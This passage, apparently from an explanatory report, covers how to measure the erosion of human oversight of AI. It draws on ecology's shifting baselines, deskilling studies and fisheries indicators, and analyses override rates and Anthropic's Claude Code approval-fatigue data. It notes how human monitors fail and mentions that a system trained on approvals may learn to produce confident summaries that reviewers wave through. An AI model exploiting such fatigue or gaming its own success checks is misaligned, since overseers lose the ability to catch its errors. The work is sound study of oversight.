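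| Started in the post | Opens now | Opened at the start, from memory | Opened at the start, from the log | Should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 2023–2024 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2025–2026 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The three groups agree about the present, and the log confirms that caseworkers used to open more files. This meets the condition set by Papworth and colleagues. Each group also thinks the right number is the one it started with, as Pauly's account predicts. If the longest-serving group had remembered opening three files when the log showed eight, they would have forgotten their own earlier practice. Had the numbers been reversed, they would have imagined the loss.

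The agency should also ask people who leave the same questions. They have less reason to protect themselves, and some remember a period that few current staff experienced. Surveying only current staff could also bias the results, because caseworkers who objected to lighter checking may have been the first to resign. Some leavers will have grievances against the agency, so it should compare their answers with the log too.

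Repeating the survey every year helps with the problem that Soga and Gaston found in the ecological studies. Perhaps the agency hired only law graduates until 2022 and then dropped the requirement. Law graduates might think that a careful caseworker opens eight files whatever the office does, and the table would look much the same. To check whether individual standards are changing, the agency could ask new caseworkers in their first week and again each year. If someone says eight in 2026 and four in 2028, their standard has changed. But experience may have taught them that four is enough, so the agency would also need to know whether more errors were getting through.

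The wording has to stay the same from year to year. If the agency replaced "open" with "review" one year, some caseworkers would start counting files for which they had read only the AI system's summary, and the reported number would rise without any change in practice. Fixed wording also lets the agency measure how memory fails. In 2030 it could ask people what they did in 2026 and compare their answers with the ones they gave in 2026.

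### False memories, fear and turnover

A memory illusion is a recalled change that did not happen, or was smaller than recalled. It is the opposite of forgetting a loss. *Shifting baselines and memory illusions* (Daw, 2010) discusses it as a problem for researchers who infer trends from interviews. Nostalgia can plausibly cause it in any office. For example, someone who dislikes the AI system may sincerely but wrongly remember that everybody used to read everything. *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (Imperial College London, 2009) announces the study by Papworth and colleagues. In it, one of the researchers warns that time can warp memories and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

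The licensing authority can estimate the size of this error because its log begins in 2024. If its reviewers recall independently examining 50% of decisions that year, but the log shows 40%, they overstate the share by a quarter. If they recall 85% for 2019 and overstate it by the same proportion, the corrected figure is 68%, close to the 70% in the records. But memories of 2019 are older and may be less accurate, so the correction is approximate. The authority should also ask about an ordinary week, because reviewers asked to describe a review from 2019 will tend to recall the most memorable one, just as fishers remember their best catch.

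Fear biases answers in the other direction. Few caseworkers will tell their manager that they approve decisions without opening the file, especially if the rules forbid it. An outside researcher can collect the answers and report only group averages. To compare a person's answers from year to year, the researcher can give each caseworker a code that the agency never sees. These measures give little protection in a team of three, where colleagues can guess who said what.

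Conservation researchers who ask about poaching sometimes use a method called randomized response, which would also suit this question. Each caseworker privately tosses a coin before answering whether they approved any decision last week without opening its file. Those who toss heads say "yes" regardless, and those who toss tails answer truthfully. If all 240 take part, about 120 will say "yes" because of the coin. If 168 say "yes", the other 48 come from the roughly 120 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that 40% of caseworkers approved an unopened file. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession. The estimate is less precise because the number of heads varies by chance, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

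High turnover is the hardest problem. Jones found that a sample covering only a narrow range of experience may need to be up to 45% larger to detect the same relationship, so the agency's 60 caseworkers might need to increase to 87. Once everyone who knew the earlier practice has left, a larger sample won't help. If a quarter of the agency's 24 longest-serving caseworkers leave each year, about eight will remain at the end of 2030 and two at the end of 2035. The agency should therefore interview these caseworkers now and keep the transcripts with its other records, even if it hasn't decided how to use the transcripts.

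## Comparing with units that work without AI

Records and memories show what oversight was like before AI. An organization can also compare units that currently use AI with units that do not. Ecologists make similar comparisons using reference sites, which are places without the change they want to study. These can be marine reserves where fishing is banned, plots fenced off from grazing animals, or remote reefs.

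*Shifting Baselines, Local Impacts, and Global Change on Coral Reefs* (Knowlton and Jackson, 2008) illustrates the need for undisturbed comparison sites with the example of a cattle ranch in the middle of a cleared Amazon. Ecologists could run good experiments there on how cattle affect the surviving plants, but they would learn almost nothing about the original rainforest. Similarly, a company in which every team uses AI can compare one AI system with another, but it has no team left in which to measure how well people do the work without AI.

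### Reefs with and without people

*Baselines and Degradation of Coral Reefs in the Northern Line Islands* (Sandin, Smith and colleagues, 2008) compares four Pacific atolls surveyed in 2005. Nobody lived on Kingman, up to 20 people stayed at a camp on Palmyra, and about 2,500 people lived on Tabuaeran and about 5,100 on Kiritimati. Divers counted the fish at 25 sites on each atoll and estimated their weight from their length. Kingman had 527 grams of fish per square meter, and sharks and other top predators made up 85% of that weight. Kiritimati had 132 grams per square meter, 19% of it top predators. Corals and the hard algae that help build reefs covered 71% of the seabed at Kingman and 21% at Kiritimati.

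Kiritimati had more fish, though, with 12 per square meter compared with 4 at Kingman, because it had many small fish and few large ones. A diver who knew only Kiritimati and counted fish without estimating their weight could have thought the reef was thriving.

However, Kiritimati's reefs also suffer about four times as much heat stress as Kingman's, and heat kills coral. Sandin and colleagues therefore looked at three other uninhabited atolls, which have even more heat stress than Kiritimati. These still had abundant coral and large predators, so heat alone probably doesn't explain the difference between Kiritimati and Kingman. An earlier survey also found twice as much fish by weight at Kiritimati in 1997, before much of its recent population growth.

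### The before-after-control-impact design

The 1997 survey matters because a single comparison of two places cannot show whether they were ever alike. Where possible, ecologists measure both places before and after a change reaches one of them. They call this the before-after-control-impact design, and economists call it difference-in-differences. The place that changes is "treated" and the other is the "control":

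effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose an organization tests its reviewers on files with known errors before some units adopt AI, and again a year later. Everyone takes both tests without AI, to show which errors people can still catch by themselves.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that adopt AI | 82% | 70% | −12 points |
| Units without AI | 80% | 78% | −2 points |

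The estimated effect is (70 − 82) − (78 − 80), or −10 points. A before-and-after comparison of the units that adopted AI would have given −12 points, but 2 of those points were also lost by the other units, perhaps because the files had become more complicated. Comparing the two groups only at the end would have given −8 points, because the units that adopted AI started 2 points ahead.

The formula assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but tests from before AI was introduced would show whether the groups had been changing by the same amount until then. If detection in the first group had already been falling by three points a year while the second group held steady, AI would probably account for only about seven of the ten points.

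With 500 known errors per group in each test, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to −17 points. That range accounts only for chance in which errors people catch. If each group were a single office, a new manager at either one could explain the whole difference, so the organization needs several offices in each group.

### How to arrange the comparison

A staggered rollout offers the best opportunity for comparison. A customs agency with 12 offices might introduce AI in four of them in January, four in July and four the following January. The last four would serve as the control for a year. The agency should choose the order at random, because offices that volunteer to go first may differ from the rest in ways that also affect detection. Once the last office adopts AI, the agency can no longer measure a loss of skill that takes more than a year to develop. It could avoid this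 by keeping one or two offices without AI for several years.

A smaller organization could keep one team without AI and send it a random share of ordinary files. Managers should not choose the files, because they might send the team only the cases that the AI system handles badly.

Days without AI cost less than separate teams because the same people work under both conditions. But if using AI on Monday makes reviewers less attentive on Tuesday, when they work without it, Tuesday's results do not show how people who have never used it would work. Comparing days can show how much the AI system helps now, but the organization also needs a measurement from before people started using it to find out how much their ability to work without it has declined.

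Finally, all staff could occasionally work without AI, perhaps one day a quarter. This would give the organization regular measurements and keep people in practice. But because of that practice, the measurements would not show how much skill people lose when they never work without AI.

### A fall in doctors' unaided detection

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that began using an AI system to spot growths in late 2021. From then on, the system was on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months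 afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% of those without it. The rate without AI had therefore fallen by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Someone who compared only the two later rates would have concluded that AI raised detection by about 3 points. But even the rate with AI was lower than the rate before its introduction, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

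Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy. If the doctors in a trial's control group have grown used to AI, they may have become worse at finding adenomas without it, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 of these trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Zhou notes that judging this suspicion requires checking whether the doctors in each control group had used AI before.

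The Polish study lacks the control half of the before-after-control-impact design because all four centers adopted AI, so something other than AI could explain its result. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022 and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

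Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed before and after, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

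A control group would have helped with several of these objections. If similar Polish centers without AI had also become busier and their detection had fallen by 4 points, the estimated effect of AI would have been only 2 points.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, offer a more favorable reading. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. The letter's authors consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills they need when AI fails or misleads, and they recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

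### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. The trial does not rule out a moderate loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

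The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary effect would matter to an organization whose AI system fails, because its reviewers, like the Polish doctors, would be working without AI soon after using it.

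*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes another reassuring study, which matched more than 4,700 examinations at one center over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve with experience over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. Like the Polish study, this study and the Norwegian trial had no group of doctors who never used AI.

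### Pilots and other users of automation

Aviation researchers have studied this problem for longer. In 2014, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If the same is true of office work, a benefits reviewer might still read a file fluently but fail to notice that a document is missing.

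*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reports a less reassuring result for manual control. In the study, 126 randomly selected pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights and so get less practice, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. The study compared the two groups at one time, so they may also have differed in ways other than practice. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, recommends practices for manual flying, and the World Economic Forum proposes that people who work with AI should have structured practice without it.

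Experiments with chatbots provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some participants an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, participants who had used the assistant solved 71% of the test problems, compared with 77% for those who had never had it. Those who reported asking mainly for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this last difference may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

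The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody lost pay for a wrong answer, so the experiment may have measured effort more than skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study closer to oversight, in which people checked claims over several weeks. AI helped them while they used it, but their accuracy on new claims immediately afterward declined from week to week.

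In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, make the problem worse. The person in charge has to follow a long, fast stream of plans and actions and repeatedly approve the next step. Over time, they stop paying close attention and get less practice at the underlying work, which the paper summarizes as "oversight degrades the overseer". If a developer then trains the system on these approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve without much thought.

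Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people can evaluate a search result at leisure, but must authorize an agent's actions as part of a plan that is already under way. This is a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder, but it does not show that skills decline over years of use. The evidence so far is stronger for a drop in effort or performance soon after people lose AI assistance than for a lasting loss of expertise. An organization can distinguish the two by having reviewers work without AI for several weeks. If their detection rate starts at 70% and returns to 80% within a month, they had mostly lost a habit, but if it stays at 70%, they may need retraining.

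### How comparison groups fail

Staff in units without AI may use it anyway, much as people poach in marine reserves. Suppose they secretly use it for 30% of their work and lose skill in proportion. Detection in those units would then fall from 80% to 75% instead of 78%, and the estimated effect of AI would shrink from −10 to −7 points. Blocking AI websites on office computers would help, but staff could still use AI on their phones. An anonymous survey could show how common the problem is.

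Units without AI may also be unusual. A manager might exempt an office from using AI because it is about to close, and its best reviewers might leave early. If detection in that office fell from 80% to 72%, the estimated effect would be only −4 points. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The gap on the later test was 17 points, compared with 6 points in the second experiment, where they screened everyone beforehand without AI.

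People may refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it repeated a study of how AI affects programmers' speed. It paid 57 experienced developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. More developers than in the original study declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

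As a result, METR considers its new estimates of AI's effect on speed unreliable. A study of oversight skills could have the same problem. If the people who depend most on AI avoid the unaided test, the study will underestimate the loss of skill. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks instead of ones that developers choose. An employer can assign the files and make the test part of the job, although people could still resign.

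Competition also makes a reference unit harder to keep, because the unit becomes relatively more expensive as AI improves. If AI halves the time per file, handling 5% of files without AI raises total staff hours by 5%. If AI cuts the time by 90%, handling the same 5% without it raises total hours by 45%. A company whose rivals have no reference unit will be tempted to close its own. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring every company in the industry to keep a unit, or several companies could share the cost of one.

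Outside changes affect even well-protected units. Palmyra's reefs lost much of their coral between 1997 and 2005 although fishing there was illegal, probably because the sea had warmed. An office without AI also receives applications that people wrote with AI, and hires graduates who used it throughout their studies. If these outside influences lowered detection by 5 points everywhere, it would fall from 82% to 65% in the units with AI and from 80% to 73% in the others. The formula would still give −10 points, although detection in the units with AI had fallen by 17. The comparison isolates the effect of using AI in a particular unit, so it cannot measure a loss that every unit shares. To measure a shared loss, the organization also has to compare both groups with a fixed historical baseline.

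### An affordable version

An organization with 40 reviewers could run a useful comparison with two days of testing per person. Before introducing AI, it would have every reviewer spend a day checking 50 files, half of which contain a known error. It would then draw lots to decide which 20 reviewers get AI first, and repeat the test a year later with new files of similar difficulty. This gives 500 known errors per group in each test, enough to detect an effect of around 10 percentage points. The tests would take 80 working days, or about 0.9% of the group's time if each person works 220 days a year. Reviewers may be more alert than usual during a test, but this should affect both groups similarly.

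Once all 40 reviewers have AI, the organization should keep one test day a year when they work without it and, if possible, leave a few randomly chosen volunteers without AI for longer. Reviewers could also record their own decisions on a small random sample of real files before seeing the AI system's answers. The AI system would then check each file before the decision goes out, so applicants would still benefit when it catches an error.

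If an organization already uses AI everywhere, it is too late to test its reviewers before they start using it, but the organization can turn AI off for a random half of them for a month and test both halves at the start and end. If the half without AI improves more, the difference in improvement is a minimum estimate of the skill those reviewers had lost, because some skills may take longer than a month to return.

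## Reading routine indicators such as override rates

Tests without AI take up staff time, so most organizations can run them only once or twice a year. Between tests they depend on indicators, easily recorded quantities that stand in for ones that are hard to observe. Review software often already logs the override rate, the share of AI outputs that human reviewers reject or change, which makes it an obvious indicator to use. Fisheries scientists have relied on similar figures for decades, and some of these looked healthy while the fish were disappearing.

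### How catch rates hid the decline of northern cod

A fleet's catch rate is its catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per hour of trawling. If fish were spread evenly and boats searched at random, halving the stock would halve the catch rate. But many fish gather in groups, and crews look for the groups. Suppose cod fill ten fishing banks, and the stock then shrinks by 80% until they fill only two, as densely as before. Crews who find those two banks still catch as much per hour. Fisheries scientists use the term hyperstability when the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock.

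Catch rates commonly stay high while fish stocks decline. Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001) found this tendency when they compared commercial catch rates with research surveys in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?* They modelled the catch rate as proportional to stock size raised to a power. A power of 1 would mean that the two fall in proportion, but their average estimates were between 0.64 and 0.75. At a power of 0.7, a stock that has lost 90% of its fish still gives 20% of the original catch rate, so judging by the catch rate alone would make the stock seem twice as large as it is.

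The best-known case is northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1991), describe how they and other government scientists overestimated the stock. The commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, which they later attributed partly to a more efficient fleet. Research surveys always gave a more pessimistic picture. The scientists usually chose a figure midway between the two because they saw no reason to trust one source more than the other.

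In 1986 the survey result jumped and came much closer to the catch rates. The assessors had reason to accept it because unusually cold water might have made the 1984 and 1985 survey results too low. Their 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tons. Three years later, they estimated that the true figure for 1986 was only about 60% of what they had thought.

Meanwhile, the fish were gathering in fewer places. Oceans North's *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse, we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019), an article by a Canadian conservation group, reports that inshore crews in the late 1980s caught less each year even though they fished more. Offshore trawlers still had good catch rates, but in a shrinking area further south.

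Scientists disagree about how much the catch rates contributed to the collapse. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, re-estimated the stock from research surveys alone. He found that catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but saw no evidence that the assumed link between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. Decisions about catch limits mattered too, so a better indicator would have helped only if managers had acted on it. For 1989, the scientists' revised estimate implied a catch of 125,000 tons under the usual harvest rule, but the actual limit was 235,000.

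Reviewers can produce a hyperstable indicator much as trawlers do. A bank's AI system might make 100 errors in 1,000 loan files, 40 of them in the 100 files it marks as uncertain. Reviewers who read all the files, at ten an hour, and catch 80% of the errors find 80 in 100 hours, or 0.8 an hour. If they read only the uncertain files, they find 32 errors in 10 hours, or 3.2 an hour. Their hourly catch quadruples, but uncaught errors rise from 20 to 68.

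### Disputes over what catches and averages measure

A fisheries indicator can also mislead because it describes what people catch rather than what is in the sea. *Fishing Down Marine Food Webs* (Pauly et al., 1998) assigned a trophic level, or position in the food web, to 220 groups of species. Plants are at level 1, the animals that eat them at 2, and large predators at around 4. The paper then averaged the levels of the world's reported landings, weighted by tonnage. The average fell from just above 3.3 in the early 1950s to below 3.1 by 1994. The paper concluded that fisheries were shifting from large predators to smaller prey and that this was unsustainable. The average later became the main marine indicator for the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty.

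In *The trophic fingerprint of marine fisheries*, Branch, Watson and colleagues (2010) tested whether the average trophic level of catches follows that of the fish in the water, using 29 long-running scientific trawl surveys. In 13 of the 29, the two tended to move in opposite directions. In the University of Washington's *Scientists question widely adopted indicator of fisheries health* (2010), Branch compares this to flipping a coin. In the Gulf of Thailand, the average in catches rose because crews had started with mussels and shrimp and moved on to predators, even though fish at all levels had declined tenfold since the 1950s. The global trend also changed markedly when scientists raised their estimate of the trophic level of anchoveta, a Peruvian anchovy caught in enormous quantities, from 2.2 to 2.7.

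*'Fishing down food chain' fails global test* (Cressey, 2010) reports that Pauly called the new results "completely invalid". He argued that fleets had expanded into the open ocean, where they caught more predators, and that this hid the depletion of coastal waters. Branch replied that the trawl surveys cover the same area every year and show no such global decline. In 2006, Essington and colleagues had already offered another explanation for falling averages. Fisheries often add species from lower in the food web while they continue to catch predators, and the North Atlantic was the only region where one fishery regularly collapsed and another replaced it. Pauly's objection also counts against the indicator, whoever is right about the oceans, because a rising average is not evidence of recovery if expansion can hide depletion.

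If the average cost of the errors that an insurer's reviewers catch in an AI system's work fell from $900 to $300, the system might be making fewer expensive errors, or the reviewers might have stopped noticing them. To find out, the insurer would have to examine a random sample of files, including those the reviewers had approved.

A few extreme populations can also change the overall result of an indicator that combines many. The Living Planet Index showed an average decline of more than 50% since 1970. Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, removed the 354 most steeply declining of its 14,700 populations, or 2.4%, and the average changed to a slight increase. When they instead removed the 2.4% that had grown fastest, the decline deepened to 71%.

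The index is so sensitive because it uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the proportional changes together and takes a root. If one population of 1,000 animals falls to 10 and another grows from 1,000 to 25,000, the geometric mean is √(0.01 × 25), or 0.5. The index falls by half, although the total number of animals has grown about twelvefold. This method is reasonable if the aim is to give every population's proportional change equal weight, but few readers would guess from the headline that the index works this way.

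Weights and gaps in the data can also change the result. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reported a decline of 20% without weights and 58% with more weight on regions and groups that have more species. *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) found that four records of a single viper population from the 1970s turned a 72% rise across Europe and northern Asia into a 17% fall. The index no longer uses that population, but similar cases remain.

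None of this shows that wildlife is safe. Leung and colleagues still found widespread declines in three groups in the Indo-Pacific, including freshwater mammals and birds. *Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index* (2023) defends a simple index as a useful overview for a broad audience. The criticism applies more strongly to using the index to decide where to act.

An agency with 20 offices could have the same problem if it averaged their review times. Suppose 19 offices review as carefully as before and one small office cuts its time per file by 99%. The geometric mean of the offices' times falls by 21%, which looks like a general decline. If that office handles one file in 200, the average time across all files falls by only about 0.5%, which looks like no real change. The agency needs the figures for each office to see that one of them has almost stopped reviewing.

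### Two reasons for a falling override rate

The override rate mixes three quantities that an organization would want to know separately:

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Here e is the AI system's error rate, d is the detection rate (the share of errors that reviewers catch), and f is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reject. The first term is the rate of justified overrides, and the second is the rate of mistaken ones.

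Consider a pension office whose AI system gets 10% of payments wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of these errors and wrongly reject 1% of the correct payments. The override rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 8.9%. Over the next two years it falls to about 3%, which could happen in either of these ways:

| | AI error rate | Detection rate | Override rate | Errors that get through, as a share of all payments |
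|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| The AI system improves | 2.5% | 80% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Reviewers stop looking | 10% | 20% | 2.9% | 8.0% |

The override rate is almost the same whether the AI system has improved or the reviewers have stopped looking, but 16 times as many wrong payments get through if the reviewers have stopped looking. Collecting more data would not help much in telling the two cases apart. In 10,000 payments, the office would expect 298 overrides if the AI system had improved and 290 if the reviewers had stopped looking, and chance alone would typically change either number by about 17.

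The number of successful appeals can help to separate the explanations. If 5% of uncorrected errors lead to a successful appeal, the office would have had about 10 successful appeals per 10,000 payments at the start. It would now have two or three if the AI system had improved, and about 40 if the reviewers had stopped looking. However, appeals arrive late, and pensioners who do not know that their payment is wrong will not appeal.

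If appeals rise while the override rate looks reassuring, the office should investigate why the two indicators disagree. Compromising between the two would repeat what the cod assessors did. The office should also be cautious when a single good result seems to settle the matter, as the 1986 survey seemed to do.

The office can solve the equation if it measures d directly, for instance by planting errors, and estimates f by having a second reviewer examine a sample of overrides and approvals. The error rate is then (override rate − f) ÷ (d − f). With an override rate of 2.9%, a detection rate of 20% and an f of 1%, the error rate is 0.019 ÷ 0.19, or 10%, so the AI system has not improved.

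### Approving commands from a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides a real example of a low override rate. By default, it long required users to approve each command before it ran. Users approved 97% of these requests, an override rate of 3%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives an earlier approval rate of 93%. A fall in overrides from 7% to 3% might mean that Claude proposed fewer bad commands, that users looked less closely, or that the requests involved different kinds of command.

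Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". In a study the company commissioned of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

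Anthropic used this result to argue for replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Users can also be critical, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. But even a detection rate several times higher would be poor for commands that can destroy data.

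The override rate could not have revealed this, because dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those, the catches add about 0.014 percentage points to the override rate. If users caught every one, they would add 0.1 points. An organization with an override rate of 3% cannot tell from that rate alone whether its reviewers catch all the dangerous commands or none, because nearly all the overrides involve other commands.

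### Approval times and the share of work reviewed

Approval times fall when reviewers stop reading, but also when they gain experience, get better software or receive easier cases. The average can also stay the same when a reviewer stops reading some of the files. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each of ten files has the same average as one who approves five files in ten seconds each and spends almost twelve minutes on each of the others. A more useful measure is the share of approvals that took less time than anyone would need to read the file.

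The share of work reviewed depends on how an organization counts work. A software team might review 90 of its 100 code changes but only half of its new code, because the ten changes it skips are large. If its AI agent starts splitting each of the reviewed changes into three, the team reviews 270 of 280 changes, or 96%, although people read the same code as before. The team could instead count lines of code, or weight each change by the damage that an error in it could do. Neither method would show whether reviewers find errors, so this indicator also needs a detection rate.

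### Why experienced users interrupt more often

An organization that uses AI agents may want to track how often people let the agents act without approval and how long they run unattended. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports both for Claude Code, based on data from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

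This would look like a decline in oversight if experienced users had not also interrupted Claude more often. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that as people learn, they move from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

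Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic raises some of them. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input no matter how closely users watch. New users start with manual approval because it was the default, so part of the change may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed at the outset from those who gave up after ten. Interruptions are not always acts of oversight. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

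Anthropic's reading is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it. About 91% of experienced users' turns contain no interruption, and in those turns an attentive user leaves the same record as one who isn't watching. A company could test the reading by finding out later which runs contained errors and comparing how often users interrupted flawed and sound runs. Suppose 16% of runs are flawed. If users interrupt 30% of the flawed runs and 5% of the sound ones, they interrupt 9% overall and are clearly noticing problems. If they interrupt 9% of each, the overall rate is the same, but the interruptions are unrelated to the errors.

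The length of unattended runs is just as hard to interpret. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so an organization that tracked only the median would have missed the change. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

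Faster models instead lower the figure. Anthropic offers a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute run to as little as 18 minutes without returning any control to people. The number of actions between human checks would be a better measure. New users can also lower the figure without anyone changing their habits. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

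The rate of human involvement also depends on the kind of work. Among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These are upper limits, because the AI classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. At these rates, a company that split its actions equally between simple and complex tasks would have an overall rate of 77%. If it moved to 80% complex tasks, the rate would fall to 71% even if people supervised each kind of task exactly as before.

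From August to December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This looks more like a real improvement in reliability. However, Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task with an error it could not detect would have counted as a success.

### Dashboards for a whole society

*Tracking AI Influence*, a website based on the thesis of gradual disempowerment, looks beyond single organizations and gathers metrics and news about AI's role in economic, cultural and social systems. A dashboard like this could at least give later readers dated values for comparison, if someone preserves the old figures and their definitions.

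Most adoption figures, like counts of delegated work, don't measure what people can still do. The share of news articles that AI drafts could double while editors still choose every subject and check every fact. It could also stay constant while an AI system takes over choosing the subjects.

A dashboard could instead follow the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, for example by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on people's work. If that share fell from 50% to 30%, governments would, on their account, have less reason to serve citizens. An aging population or a cut in income tax could produce the same fall, so the dashboard would also need to track workers' share of national income. Chan and colleagues similarly propose tracking how much of AI companies' research spending goes to capital, such as computing power, and how much to labor.

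Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough. They would be particularly concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its AI-generated work. A dashboard that merged such figures into one score would hide the fact that both had risen, and the score would depend on how they were weighted, as the Living Planet Index does. Showing the figures separately avoids this. Companies may refuse to publish some of them, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Such totals protect trade secrets but can hide one company that has given up far more control than the others.

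### When an indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, a government could have raised the average trophic level of its fisheries' catches by closing a shrimp fishery or subsidizing tuna boats, without protecting the predators in its waters.

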